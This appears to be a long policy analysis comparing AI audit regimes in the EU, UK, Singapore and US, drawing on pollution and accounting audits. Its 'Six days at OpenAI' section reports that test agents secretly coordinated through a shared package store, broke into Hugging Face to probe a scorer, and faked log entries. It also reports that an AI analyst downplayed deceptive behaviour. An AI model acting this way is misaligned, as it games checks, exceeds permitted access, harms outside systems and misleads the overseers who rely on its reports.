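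The Code's rule on outside evaluators covers tests of models, not audits of companies. Evaluators do not have to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which is the main job of an auditor in Illinois. Outside security reviews are compulsory only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the company itself would probably judge first.

### When the Commission does the testing

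The Decoder reported that an early draft of the Code named the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as a possible tester before release. The final rule on outside evaluators does not mention the office in that role, but the AI Act gives it a separate power to test models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if a developer's answers to its questions are insufficient. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

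The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also order the company to switch off its logging so that it can't watch what they test. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered outside evaluators similar access only voluntarily. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the law.

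The Commission chooses the experts, and the developer can only object to them. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. That is probably sensible, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models, including METR's staff, have worked with the companies that build them.

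The Commission can draw some of these experts from a scientific panel of 60 people that it appointed on 1 June 2026. They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and at least 80% must come from the EU and its close partner countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel mostly gives advice, but if a majority of its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal warning called a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the Commission to use its powers after an alert but does not require it to. A third of the members can also ask the office to request information from a developer, and the office can refuse. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

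The European Commission lists Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, as a member of the panel. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, are members too. Bengio also co-wrote AVERI's paper on audit levels. European and American support for outside assessment therefore comes partly from the same people.

Europe's system combines private assessment with public inspection. Developers choose the first evaluators. Before release, they send the AI Office a file that includes any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If officials doubt a report, they can gather their own evidence. This should discourage developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but only if the office has enough skilled people to repeat difficult tests. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting wanted the office's safety unit to grow to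 100 staff. They complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

The summer's break-ins gave the office its first serious case. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

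Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a public product, so the exemption might cover only part of that incident. If the exemption does apply, the Commission would have little power over the kind of internal testing that went wrong. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, and formal investigations could begin that month, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

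### Why did Britain start with a profession?

Britain's plan is about "assurance", which means any way of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, including audits. The government estimated that 524 companies sold such services in Britain in 2024 and contributed about £1 billion to the economy. Only a small share of them were third-party firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that customers could not easily tell which firms were good. Some certificates in AI assurance existed, but no accredited body had issued any.

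DSIT considered three ways to raise quality:

| Option | What someone would check | DSIT's view |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and knowledge | The best place to start, though suitable training is scarce |
| Certification of processes | A method, such as a procedure for bias audits | Too early, because a certificate could imply agreement on methods that does not exist |
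| Accreditation of firms | A firm's competence and impartiality | Too early, because there are few standards to judge firms against |

DSIT also thought it was too early to set up a regulator for the profession. It wanted a group of professional bodies and other organisations to spend the first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, listing the skills the work requires and finding out what information auditors need from their clients. Certification could follow, perhaps starting with auditors, because auditing was more mature than the rest of the field.

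The roadmap does not propose a legal duty to be audited. Its description of the market suggests a good reason to wait, since a duty would force companies to buy services whose quality nobody can judge. Illinois instead set a date for the first audits and left the profession to develop by then. The risk in Britain is that few people will train for a job that no law requires anyone to pay for. techUK, a trade association whose members include companies that could sell assurance, is more optimistic. It argues in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors, insurers and corporate buyers are already asking for evidence of assurance.

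By mid-2026 the group existed. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chaired it, and techUK ran an industry advisory group. techUK's *One year on* (2026) announced a meeting on 28 September to discuss the roadmap's first year. UKAS, the national accreditation body, was working on accreditation for firms that certify how organisations manage AI. DSIT had promised an £11 million fund for new ways to assess highly capable systems, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

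Britain deals with the most dangerous models separately, through tests run by its AI Security Institute. DSIT describes the institute's remit as security risks from advanced AI, whereas private assurance firms are meant to serve everyone who builds or uses AI. The institute's expert testers don't depend on fees from developers, but they can't require access to a model. Public testers also haven't settled their methods. According to the institute, an international network that discussed testing with the industry was still debating whether each test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm.

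### What happened when Singapore paired testers with users?

In February 2025 a Singapore government agency and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how to test the products businesses build with AI, rather than the underlying models. A made-up answer might be tolerable from an office help desk but dangerous in a hospital, and a test of the model alone cannot show how it will behave once a company has connected it to the company's records and software.

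The pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that used AI. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the products had to be in use or about to be, and the testers had to come from outside the organisations that had built or deployed them. The testers examined how well the products worked, not whether the companies had followed proper procedures. Some organisations chose their own tester, and the foundation helped match others with one.

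Most of the products were fairly low-risk. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2025), only five of the 17 were for customers or the public, and 12 involved a person alongside the AI. Participants most often tested for risks such as inaccurate answers, unsafe content and unfair bias.

The AI Verify Foundation reported that participants could easily run tests and calculate scores but struggled to decide what to test and what the results meant. Companies could not tell from a general list of AI risks which ones mattered for their products, and the foundation advised them not to expect ready-made test data to suit their needs. Human experts were essential at every stage. Testers could use one AI model to grade another's answers, but people had to check the grading carefully.

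These lessons come from volunteers, and the pilot was not designed to show whether outside testers find more faults than a company's own staff. The tests were also not independent audits in the strict sense, because there was no shared standard for a product to pass or fail. Participants asked for industry standards and a way to accredit testers. Singapore responded with draft voluntary guidelines on four risks, including made-up answers and leaks of private data. In July 2025 it turned the pilot into a continuing programme, according to the OECD.

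### Do they want auditors for the same reasons?

The EU's reasons are closest to those of American lawmakers. Three of the four systemic risks the Code singles out (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control) are also the main concerns behind American proposals for frontier developers. The fourth is large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, which could do serious damage without killing anyone.

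Britain and Singapore mainly want auditors to help businesses adopt AI. In the UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), the British minister said the plan was meant to build trust, grow the economy and make Britain attractive to businesses. In *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*, Tan told business leaders in Singapore that "trust is a business risk", because hesitant customers make a company less competitive. Both governments also hope to develop a new industry that can sell its services abroad.

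An auditor who reassures customers may not protect anyone else. A bank will pay to learn whether its chatbot gives customers wrong information, because the bank would suffer from those mistakes. It has little reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the victims would be strangers. Markets for assurance can therefore grow quickly without producing the audits that American lawmakers have in mind, and Britain still needs a public institute for the most serious risks.

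The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not settle which approach is better because it makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* points out. It summarises the evidence on AI's abilities, risks and safety, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). These nominations are not evidence that the governments want compulsory audits.

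## What do the supporters of audits still disagree about?

The leading American proposals would all let outsiders examine AI developers, but the same company could get a clean report under one and a damning report under another. The table compares nine designs as they stood in early December 2026.

| Design | What outsiders examine | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the auditor | Compulsory? | What follows a bad finding |
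|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework | Mostly the company | The company | Yes, from 2028 | The attorney general can sue for fines |
| California SB 813 | Compliance with state law | The state sets criteria for verifiers, drawing on outside standards | The company | No | Nothing automatic; a court can consider the audit |
| Great American AI Act draft | Compliance, and whether the framework is good enough | Congress sets a general test, which licensed verifiers apply | The company, from a licensed list | Yes | Attorneys general can sue for fines or a court order |
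| FRONTIER Act | Compliance; at very large companies, also whether the framework is good enough | The company, above a federal minimum | The company, from a licensed list if it is very large | Yes | Fines for breaking the framework, advice if it is weak, suspension in an emergency |
| Anthropic's framework | The company's report on its risks | A government agency | Usually the company, though an agency might assign one | Yes | An agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases |
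| OpenAI's blueprint | Compliance; separately, models before release and matters such as security | Mostly the company; CAISI sets audit methods | The company, for the annual audit | Yes | CAISI can recommend changes but not block a model |
| Hassabis's standards body | Models before release | The body, under government supervision | Nobody; the body does the testing | Yes, if it copied FINRA | The body could discipline members, if it copied FINRA |
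| AVERI paper | The whole company | Outside standards, mostly still unwritten | Usually the company, though it can't pay directly at the highest levels | No | Customers, investors or insurers may react |
| White House accord | The company's internal controls | Each company | The company | No | A board committee evaluates the report |

### Checking the rules or judging them

An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework has a fairly clear job. The company either ran the tests it promised or did not, so two competent auditors should usually agree. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares this with marking an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer. King therefore likes the FRONTIER Act's tiers, which reserve the harder job for a few very large companies.

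He also found a gap in those tiers. They depend on revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent more than $10 billion before it had anything to sell would not count as very large. With less than $50 million in revenue, it would not count as large either, so it would not have to hire any kind of auditor.

Judging a model's safety is also less reliable than checking compliance, and failing a company on a poor test doesn't make anyone safer. CDT says it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

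Compliance audits give developers a reason to promise less. Under the Illinois Act, a company can be fined for breaking a strict framework but not for following a lax one. A lawyer advising a developer would therefore have good reason to remove every specific promise the Act does not require.

Fathom wants verifiers to test the whole product, and compares testing the model without its tools and software to crash-testing an engine instead of a car. In June it wrote that the House draft required verifiers to examine models with their own tools. But the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes verifiers who check compliance and judge whether the framework is adequate.

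The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is similar. It would let a licensed verifier, or IVO, demand access to the developer's systems, but no clause requires the verifier to run the model. The verifier could probably rely on the developer's own test results if its approved plan allowed this.

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give each new model a multiple-choice biology test and to add stronger filters if the model scores above 95%. One model scores 90%, so the developer releases it with ordinary filters, having done everything it promised. Biologists who spent a week with the model would discover that it can guide a beginner through the hard steps of making a dangerous virus, but the framework doesn't require such a trial.

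In Illinois, the auditor would probably report no violation. The law that the General Assembly passed requires a framework to describe how the company defines its danger thresholds, and this company's framework does. The auditor's recommendations have to cover the company's processes "for ensuring compliance", which are working. The auditor could add that the threshold is far too high, but wouldn't have to, and a high threshold alone would not give the attorney general grounds to sue. The company could then tell customers that it had passed an independent audit. It would face legal trouble only if it had also misled the public about the danger.

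Under the FRONTIER Act, the result would depend on the company's size. If the company was large but not very large, its auditor would find that it had followed its framework. The Commerce Department might have set a minimum standard that ruled out such a lax threshold, but the House text limits the annual audit to compliance with the company's framework. An official might therefore have to notice the problem by reading the published framework.

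A very large company's IVO would have to judge the framework and would probably report that the test was too easy and the threshold too high. The IVO could still pass the company if it thought the model's benefits outweighed the danger. If the company ignored the advice, the department could order another assessment to check on the recommended changes.

The company could keep its threshold and continue selling the model without a fine, unless the department's own rules required the change. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model only after finding that the danger was present or impending.

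Anthropic's proposal would make action most likely. An independent evaluator with access to the model could ask it harder questions and publicly dispute the company's report on the danger. An agency could then seek a fine or a ban on further releases. This depends on the evaluator looking beyond the company's quiz, because one who only checked the reasoning in the report could miss the problem too.

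### One examiner or several?

King argues that a competitive market would attract people whom no single agency could hire, such as former engineers from AI companies and insurance specialists. Each verifier would build a track record, and the government could take away its licence for biased or careless work. Competition also limits the damage from one examiner's blind spots, because a single body with a poor biology test would use it on every company.

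But King also writes that no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. Careful work takes time and costs money, so developers who choose their own verifiers may avoid the careful ones. The government can revoke a careless verifier's licence only if it notices the carelessness.

With a single body like the one Hassabis proposed, no company could choose an easier examiner. Scarce specialists could work together, and fewer outsiders would handle dangerous secrets. But companies would have only one body to lobby, and the public would have no second opinion if that body was wrong.

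Competition between IVOs might also be weaker than it looks. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment as long as it stays responsible for the whole. If only a few organisations can test for biological risks, competing IVOs may hire the same one.

Who picks the verifier probably matters more than how many verifiers there are. Anthropic's option of assigning verifiers at random would keep the range of verifiers that a market offers, but remove most of their incentive to be lenient with customers.

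### Private auditors or government inspectors?

Government inspectors don't need fees from the companies they examine, and the law can give them powers that private auditors lack, as European Union law does.

Supporters of private auditors reply that governments cannot hire enough experts. The sponsors of the June draft tried to ease this problem. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. The FRONTIER Act does not include CAISI, but King wants Congress to invest in it anyway, so that it can supply shared testing methods while private organisations carry out the assessments.

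Private auditing reduces the government's need for experts, but not by as much as its supporters suggest. Before licensing an IVO, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find every element of its plan adequate to keep risks acceptable. An official who could not design a good test for biological risks would struggle to judge whether an IVO's test was good. The bill's expert panels would help by advising on licences. The department could also have findings checked, but only by an IVO, whereas the EU's AI Office can test a model itself.

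Inspectors are also exposed to political pressure. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies. An inspector who found problems with a popular model might get little support from such an administration, and another administration might use inspections to punish a company it disliked. Private auditors are better protected from this pressure, though less than it seems if a political appointee controls their licences.

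### Who could stop a release?

Fathom calls this "one of the central design questions" and noted in June that the proposals ranged widely, from OpenAI's, which would give the government an advisory role, to Anthropic's, which would give it the power to block.

The main argument for blocking a release is that a fine or lawsuit afterward may come too late. A fine cannot undo an engineered epidemic, and a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall them.

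The argument for courts is that officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse their power. The FRONTIER Act, which came after Fathom's comparison, gives companies some protection from this, though not right away. A company could ask for a hearing on a provisional suspension, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to show adequate evidence for it. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the suspension until the Secretary issued a final order. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales because of a false alarm, which is a long time in this industry. That may be acceptable when the alternative is a disaster, but it makes the quality of the evidence very important.

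People who want auditors to advise developers rather than block releases can point to the limits of current testing. If a test can't reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones, an auditor with the power to block releases could block safe models by mistake. Employees might also speak more freely to an auditor who can't stop their launch. But between 2023 and 2025 outside testers could only advise, and developers were free to ignore them.

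The FRONTIER Act offers few options between advice and an emergency suspension. This is a problem in cases like the company with the weak biology test, whose model is dangerous even though an attack may not be imminent. A power to order a specific fix, with quick review by a court, would suit that case better than advice or a suspension.

### Which harms should auditors look for?

The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law are both about catastrophes. Harm to people counts only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 of them. Neither law would cover a chatbot that encouraged 100 people to harm themselves, each on a different day, or a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants.

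Even these two laws differ on cyberattacks. The federal bill covers a model that helps someone build a cyber weapon, if the help is not publicly available. The Illinois definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but its clause on helping people build weapons mentions only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. An Illinois developer's framework could therefore omit the risk that a model helps human hackers, and its auditor might have no reason to object.

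A narrow scope has practical advantages. An auditor who knows about virology and computer security may know little about hiring, and a team that has to examine everything may do it poorly. Discrimination also depends heavily on how an employer or a bank uses a model, which the developer may not know. People who disagree about what counts as fair can still agree that models should not help anyone build a biological weapon.

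Supporters of a wider scope argue that discrimination and harm to vulnerable users are already happening, while the catastrophes are mostly predictions. Auditors with access to a company's records could look into both. AVERI's paper includes some social harms. California's new laws also cover more than catastrophes. The audits they define concern compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and state law includes rules on discrimination and consumer protection.

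In Illinois, the sponsor of another bill tried to combine the two aims by requiring frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan". But the General Assembly's synopsis mentions independent audits only for large frontier developers. A company that ran a popular chatbot on someone else's model would have had to publish a plan but would not have needed an independent audit.

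These aims can coexist in separate laws. The FRONTIER Act overrides state audit rules only where they concern catastrophic risk, so it appears to leave states free to require audits for discrimination. The danger is more political than legal, because once Congress has passed a law on AI audits, legislators may feel they have dealt with the subject.

### Should an audit protect a company in court?

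An honest audit can hurt the company that pays for it. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports may "become roadmaps for regulators" by exposing weak governance or gaps between policy and practice. The findings could also become evidence in lawsuits. Cooley therefore advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. A company that takes this advice too far might route its most worrying discussions through lawyers, leaving the auditor fewer records to review.

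Legal protection could make companies more willing to be open and to volunteer for an audit, but it could also leave people injured by a certified product with less legal recourse.

By late 2026 this argument had weakened, partly because more proposals made audits compulsory, and a company doesn't need a reward for an audit it has to undergo. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had asked for blanket protection in June. Illinois gives audited companies no special protection. Individuals can't sue over violations of its Act, but they keep their rights under other laws. California's compromise on audits as evidence seems fair to both sides, as long as the court also learns what the auditor did not examine.

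The FRONTIER Act, like the June draft, gives the protection to the verifier. An IVO could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct, and it could not be guilty of that if it had followed the bill's requirements and the government's rules. This would let IVOs report bad news without fear of ruin, but it would also encourage them to follow the approved procedure even when they suspected it was missing something.

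### State or federal rules?

States have acted while Congress has not. When California's governor signed SB 813, the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said the state was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. States can also try different designs, and others can copy the ones that work.

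A frontier model is the same in every state, so three state audits of one developer would mostly examine the same evidence. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws because they would create a separate audit regime while national and international standards were still developing. The federal government also knows more about weapons and foreign spies than any state does.

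OpenAI supported California's two laws while urging Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI also backed the matching laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If states keep copying one another, companies get most of the benefit of a single law without waiting for Congress.

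The harder question is whether a federal law should stop states from going further. The June draft would have blocked state laws on developing AI models, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override the three states' laws on frontier developers. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against it. Some conservatives in Congress also opposed it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

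The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban on state rules won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the June draft "net-negative as written" but called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His change of mind suggests that much of the disagreement over the June draft was about how far it would restrict state rules, not about whether auditors should examine AI companies.

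But the bill's supporters describe the ban in different ways. King presents it as covering new state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. The sponsors therefore evidently meant the ban to cover Illinois's audit requirement, even though the bill forbids only "new" obligations.

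Some companies could then escape audits, because the federal audit applies only to developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, while Illinois has no spending test. A rich conglomerate that trained one frontier model for $900 million would have to hire an auditor under Illinois's law but not under the federal one. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states demand more, but developers would then lose the single set of rules that many of them want in return for accepting audits.

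## Can auditors be independent and skilled enough?

Most American laws and proposals let an AI developer choose and pay its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have chosen and paid their pollution auditors since 1996, and a randomised experiment there gives some of the best evidence of how auditors behave under this arrangement.

### What Gujarat's pollution auditors reported

On paper, Gujarat's rules were strict. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, and the team had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the readings, so auditors were evidently skipping some readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed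 them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to undergo audits, put 233 of them in a new scheme at random and left the other 240 under the old rules. The new scheme changed four things:

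- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A common fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
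- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to falsely report that pollution was within the limit.

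Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

### How much of this applies to AI?

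Gujarat shows that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not keep auditors honest when their clients choose and pay them. Illinois will rely on weaker safeguards, since its audit law requires neither a licence nor rotation.

The experiment doesn't show that a common fund would be enough on its own, because the researchers made all the changes at once and could not separate their effects. They thought the changes depended on one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor paid by the fund if no one repeated the auditor's readings, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win more business if auditors were not assigned at random.

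Repeat readings would be the hardest part of Gujarat's audit system to copy for AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney in the same way should get similar numbers, so a regulator can catch a false report by repeating the reading. A second AI auditor could rerun a model test, but might honestly disagree with the first about whether a company's safety staff have enough authority. Random assignment would also be harder to copy, because it works better with many auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while a lottery among three or four capable AI evaluators would often pick one that already works with the developer.

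In other ways, a small market makes reform easier. Even at $2 million per audit, auditing all six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $12 million a year, which they could easily afford. A second team could check part of every audit instead of one in five. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would separate the developer's payment from the choice of auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also proposes a fund and calls the current arrangements unsustainable. But a developer could still obstruct an auditor it disliked, so a fund would work best alongside a legal right of access.

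### What finance changed after Enron

Accounting reformers let companies keep paying their own auditors but tried to limit the influence of that money. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. An auditor in that position could lose both the audit and the other work by reporting bad news.

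Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It put the auditors of listed companies under a private nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. It also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt that idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, including Sarbanes-Oxley, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

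Legislators could copy the oversight board and the limits on other services for AI auditing. BSA (2024), a software trade association, notes that audits in finance and cybersecurity rest on strong standards and robust oversight. AI auditors have less of both. Those that specialise in frontier AI also have only a handful of developers to work with, whereas a large accounting firm can survive losing one client.

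The EU applied some of the lessons from finance to online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must not accept a fee that depends on the result, and must step aside after ten years in a row. If the report is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

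The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms had done many of the audits. Several reports found that platforms had failed to meet particular duties, so auditors will sometimes criticise a paying client. It is harder to tell how much they missed, because nobody repeated their work as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Some duties also have no clear test for compliance. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a complaints system, but needs much more judgement to decide whether the platform has done enough to reduce risks to elections.

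### Six days at OpenAI

A developer can influence outside investigators without paying them a fee. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

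OpenAI had been giving its agents a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

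About 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, rather than for the answers. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries, all small-scale as far as METR could tell.

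The investigators had much better access than METR had in its tests of OpenAI's models in 2025. They received about 1,300 records that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or use the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that the larger set covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The extra time also let the investigators correct a basic mistake.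 Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated hundreds of others.

### How independent was METR?

OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could describe the terms of the inquiry, and it told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the removals disclosed in the report.

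METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to analyse the records with the company's model. The investigators could not have covered so much material without the credits. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A less helpful company could have severely hampered the inquiry just by leaving that limit unchanged.

METR also acknowledged in a footnote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls as it drafted, edited and redacted the report, though METR stands by its conclusions. The admission makes METR more believable, but it also confirms that dependence on a developer's goodwill can affect a report even when the developer pays no fee.

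Some investigators depend on that goodwill less than others. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone writing for Redwood said that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access similar to what the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash, and suggested a law to compel it after sufficiently serious incidents. That would address the cause of METR's difficulty, because investigators with a legal right to access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

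### Who can do the work?

The inquiry also had too few people to read all the evidence. Many of the agents' records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it left a large amount of data out of one early chart and described an agent's malicious and deceptive behaviour too charitably. METR found no clear case of lying but was not confident it would have noticed one. Using a rival company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send its secrets to a competitor.

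AI still made the inquiry possible, because three people could not have read the records in six days. It can therefore ease the shortage of auditors if people check enough of its work to know how often it is wrong.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team should include every role on the development team. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes him as saying that a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". Few organisations could meet that standard for a frontier developer. AI companies compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more. People who used to work for those companies are an obvious source of auditors, but they may have friends there or want to return.

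Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards also worry about outside evaluators who work inside a company. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

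Independence and skill conflict, because the auditors who talk to staff every day will learn the most about the company and probably make the most friends there. An auditing organisation could rotate the auditors it sends, so that it keeps its knowledge of the company while each person stays only for a limited time. Colleagues who have never worked at the company could also review the findings before publication.

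More experts would not solve every problem, because the science of testing is immature. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) found that few assessment methods come with evidence that they work in practice. It offers auditors a prototype toolkit, including interview questions for everyone responsible for a system and a scale for grading the company's process and its results. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

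This objection is strongest against audits meant to determine whether a model is safe. Auditors can check a company's records and practices without a mature science of testing. METR had no agreed standard for investigating a thousand cooperating agents, but it still established much of what the agents did and why.

### A weak duty in New York City

Even a skilled and independent auditor can achieve little under a badly designed law. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and post the results. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these employers must also tell job candidates about the tools.

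The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.5. The auditor reports this ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

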